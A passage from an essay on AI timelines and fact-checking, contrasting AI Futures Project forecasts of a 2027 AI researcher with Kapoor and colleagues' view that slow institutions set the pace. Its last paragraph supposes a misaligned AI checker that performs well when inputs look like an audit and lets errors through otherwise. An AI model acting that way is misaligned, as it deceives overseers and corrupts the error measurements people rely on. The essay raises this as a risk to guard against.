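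Lastly, the formula is useful only if someone can measure *q*. An auditor can find out whether a citation exists, but two experts may never agree on whether a research method is "the most promising". For claims like that, an organisation can't show that errors have become rare enough to stop checking.

### Fast AI and slow institutions

How soon *q* falls depends partly on how fast AI improves. On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different views of the next few years.

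Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Those tasks would presumably include checking facts.

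Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. When Lifland's group extrapolated from this and other trends, the simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the arrival of the AI researcher, and the group's own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

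Relying so heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company is a reason for caution. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. Their forecasts have moved a lot this year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little change in August. The sharp revision in November followed an acceleration that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

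The group had earlier predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The same forecasters have been surprised in both directions within a year, so it is risky to plan staffing around any one date.

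Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the other view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the slower pace of change in people and organisations will determine when it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They still want institutions to change, with reforms that would make drug testing faster.

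Both groups could be right about much of this, because Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast what AI will be able to do inside leading companies, while Kapoor and colleagues ask when everyone else will adapt. For example, the EU's oversight rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. If the faster forecast is right, companies will be appointing human overseers for the first time just as AI overtakes the best human researchers.

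The two groups differ more clearly over open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. For the 2027 forecast to come true, this gap would have to close, at least in AI research, because an AI system that could replace the best researchers would have to choose good questions and interpret ambiguous results.

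Even then, a more capable checker might not be more trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies aren't on track to align such a system, that is, to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned checker could perform well when its inputs looked like an audit and let errors through at other times. The measured value of *q* would then be too low, and people who relied on the calculation would stop checking too soon.
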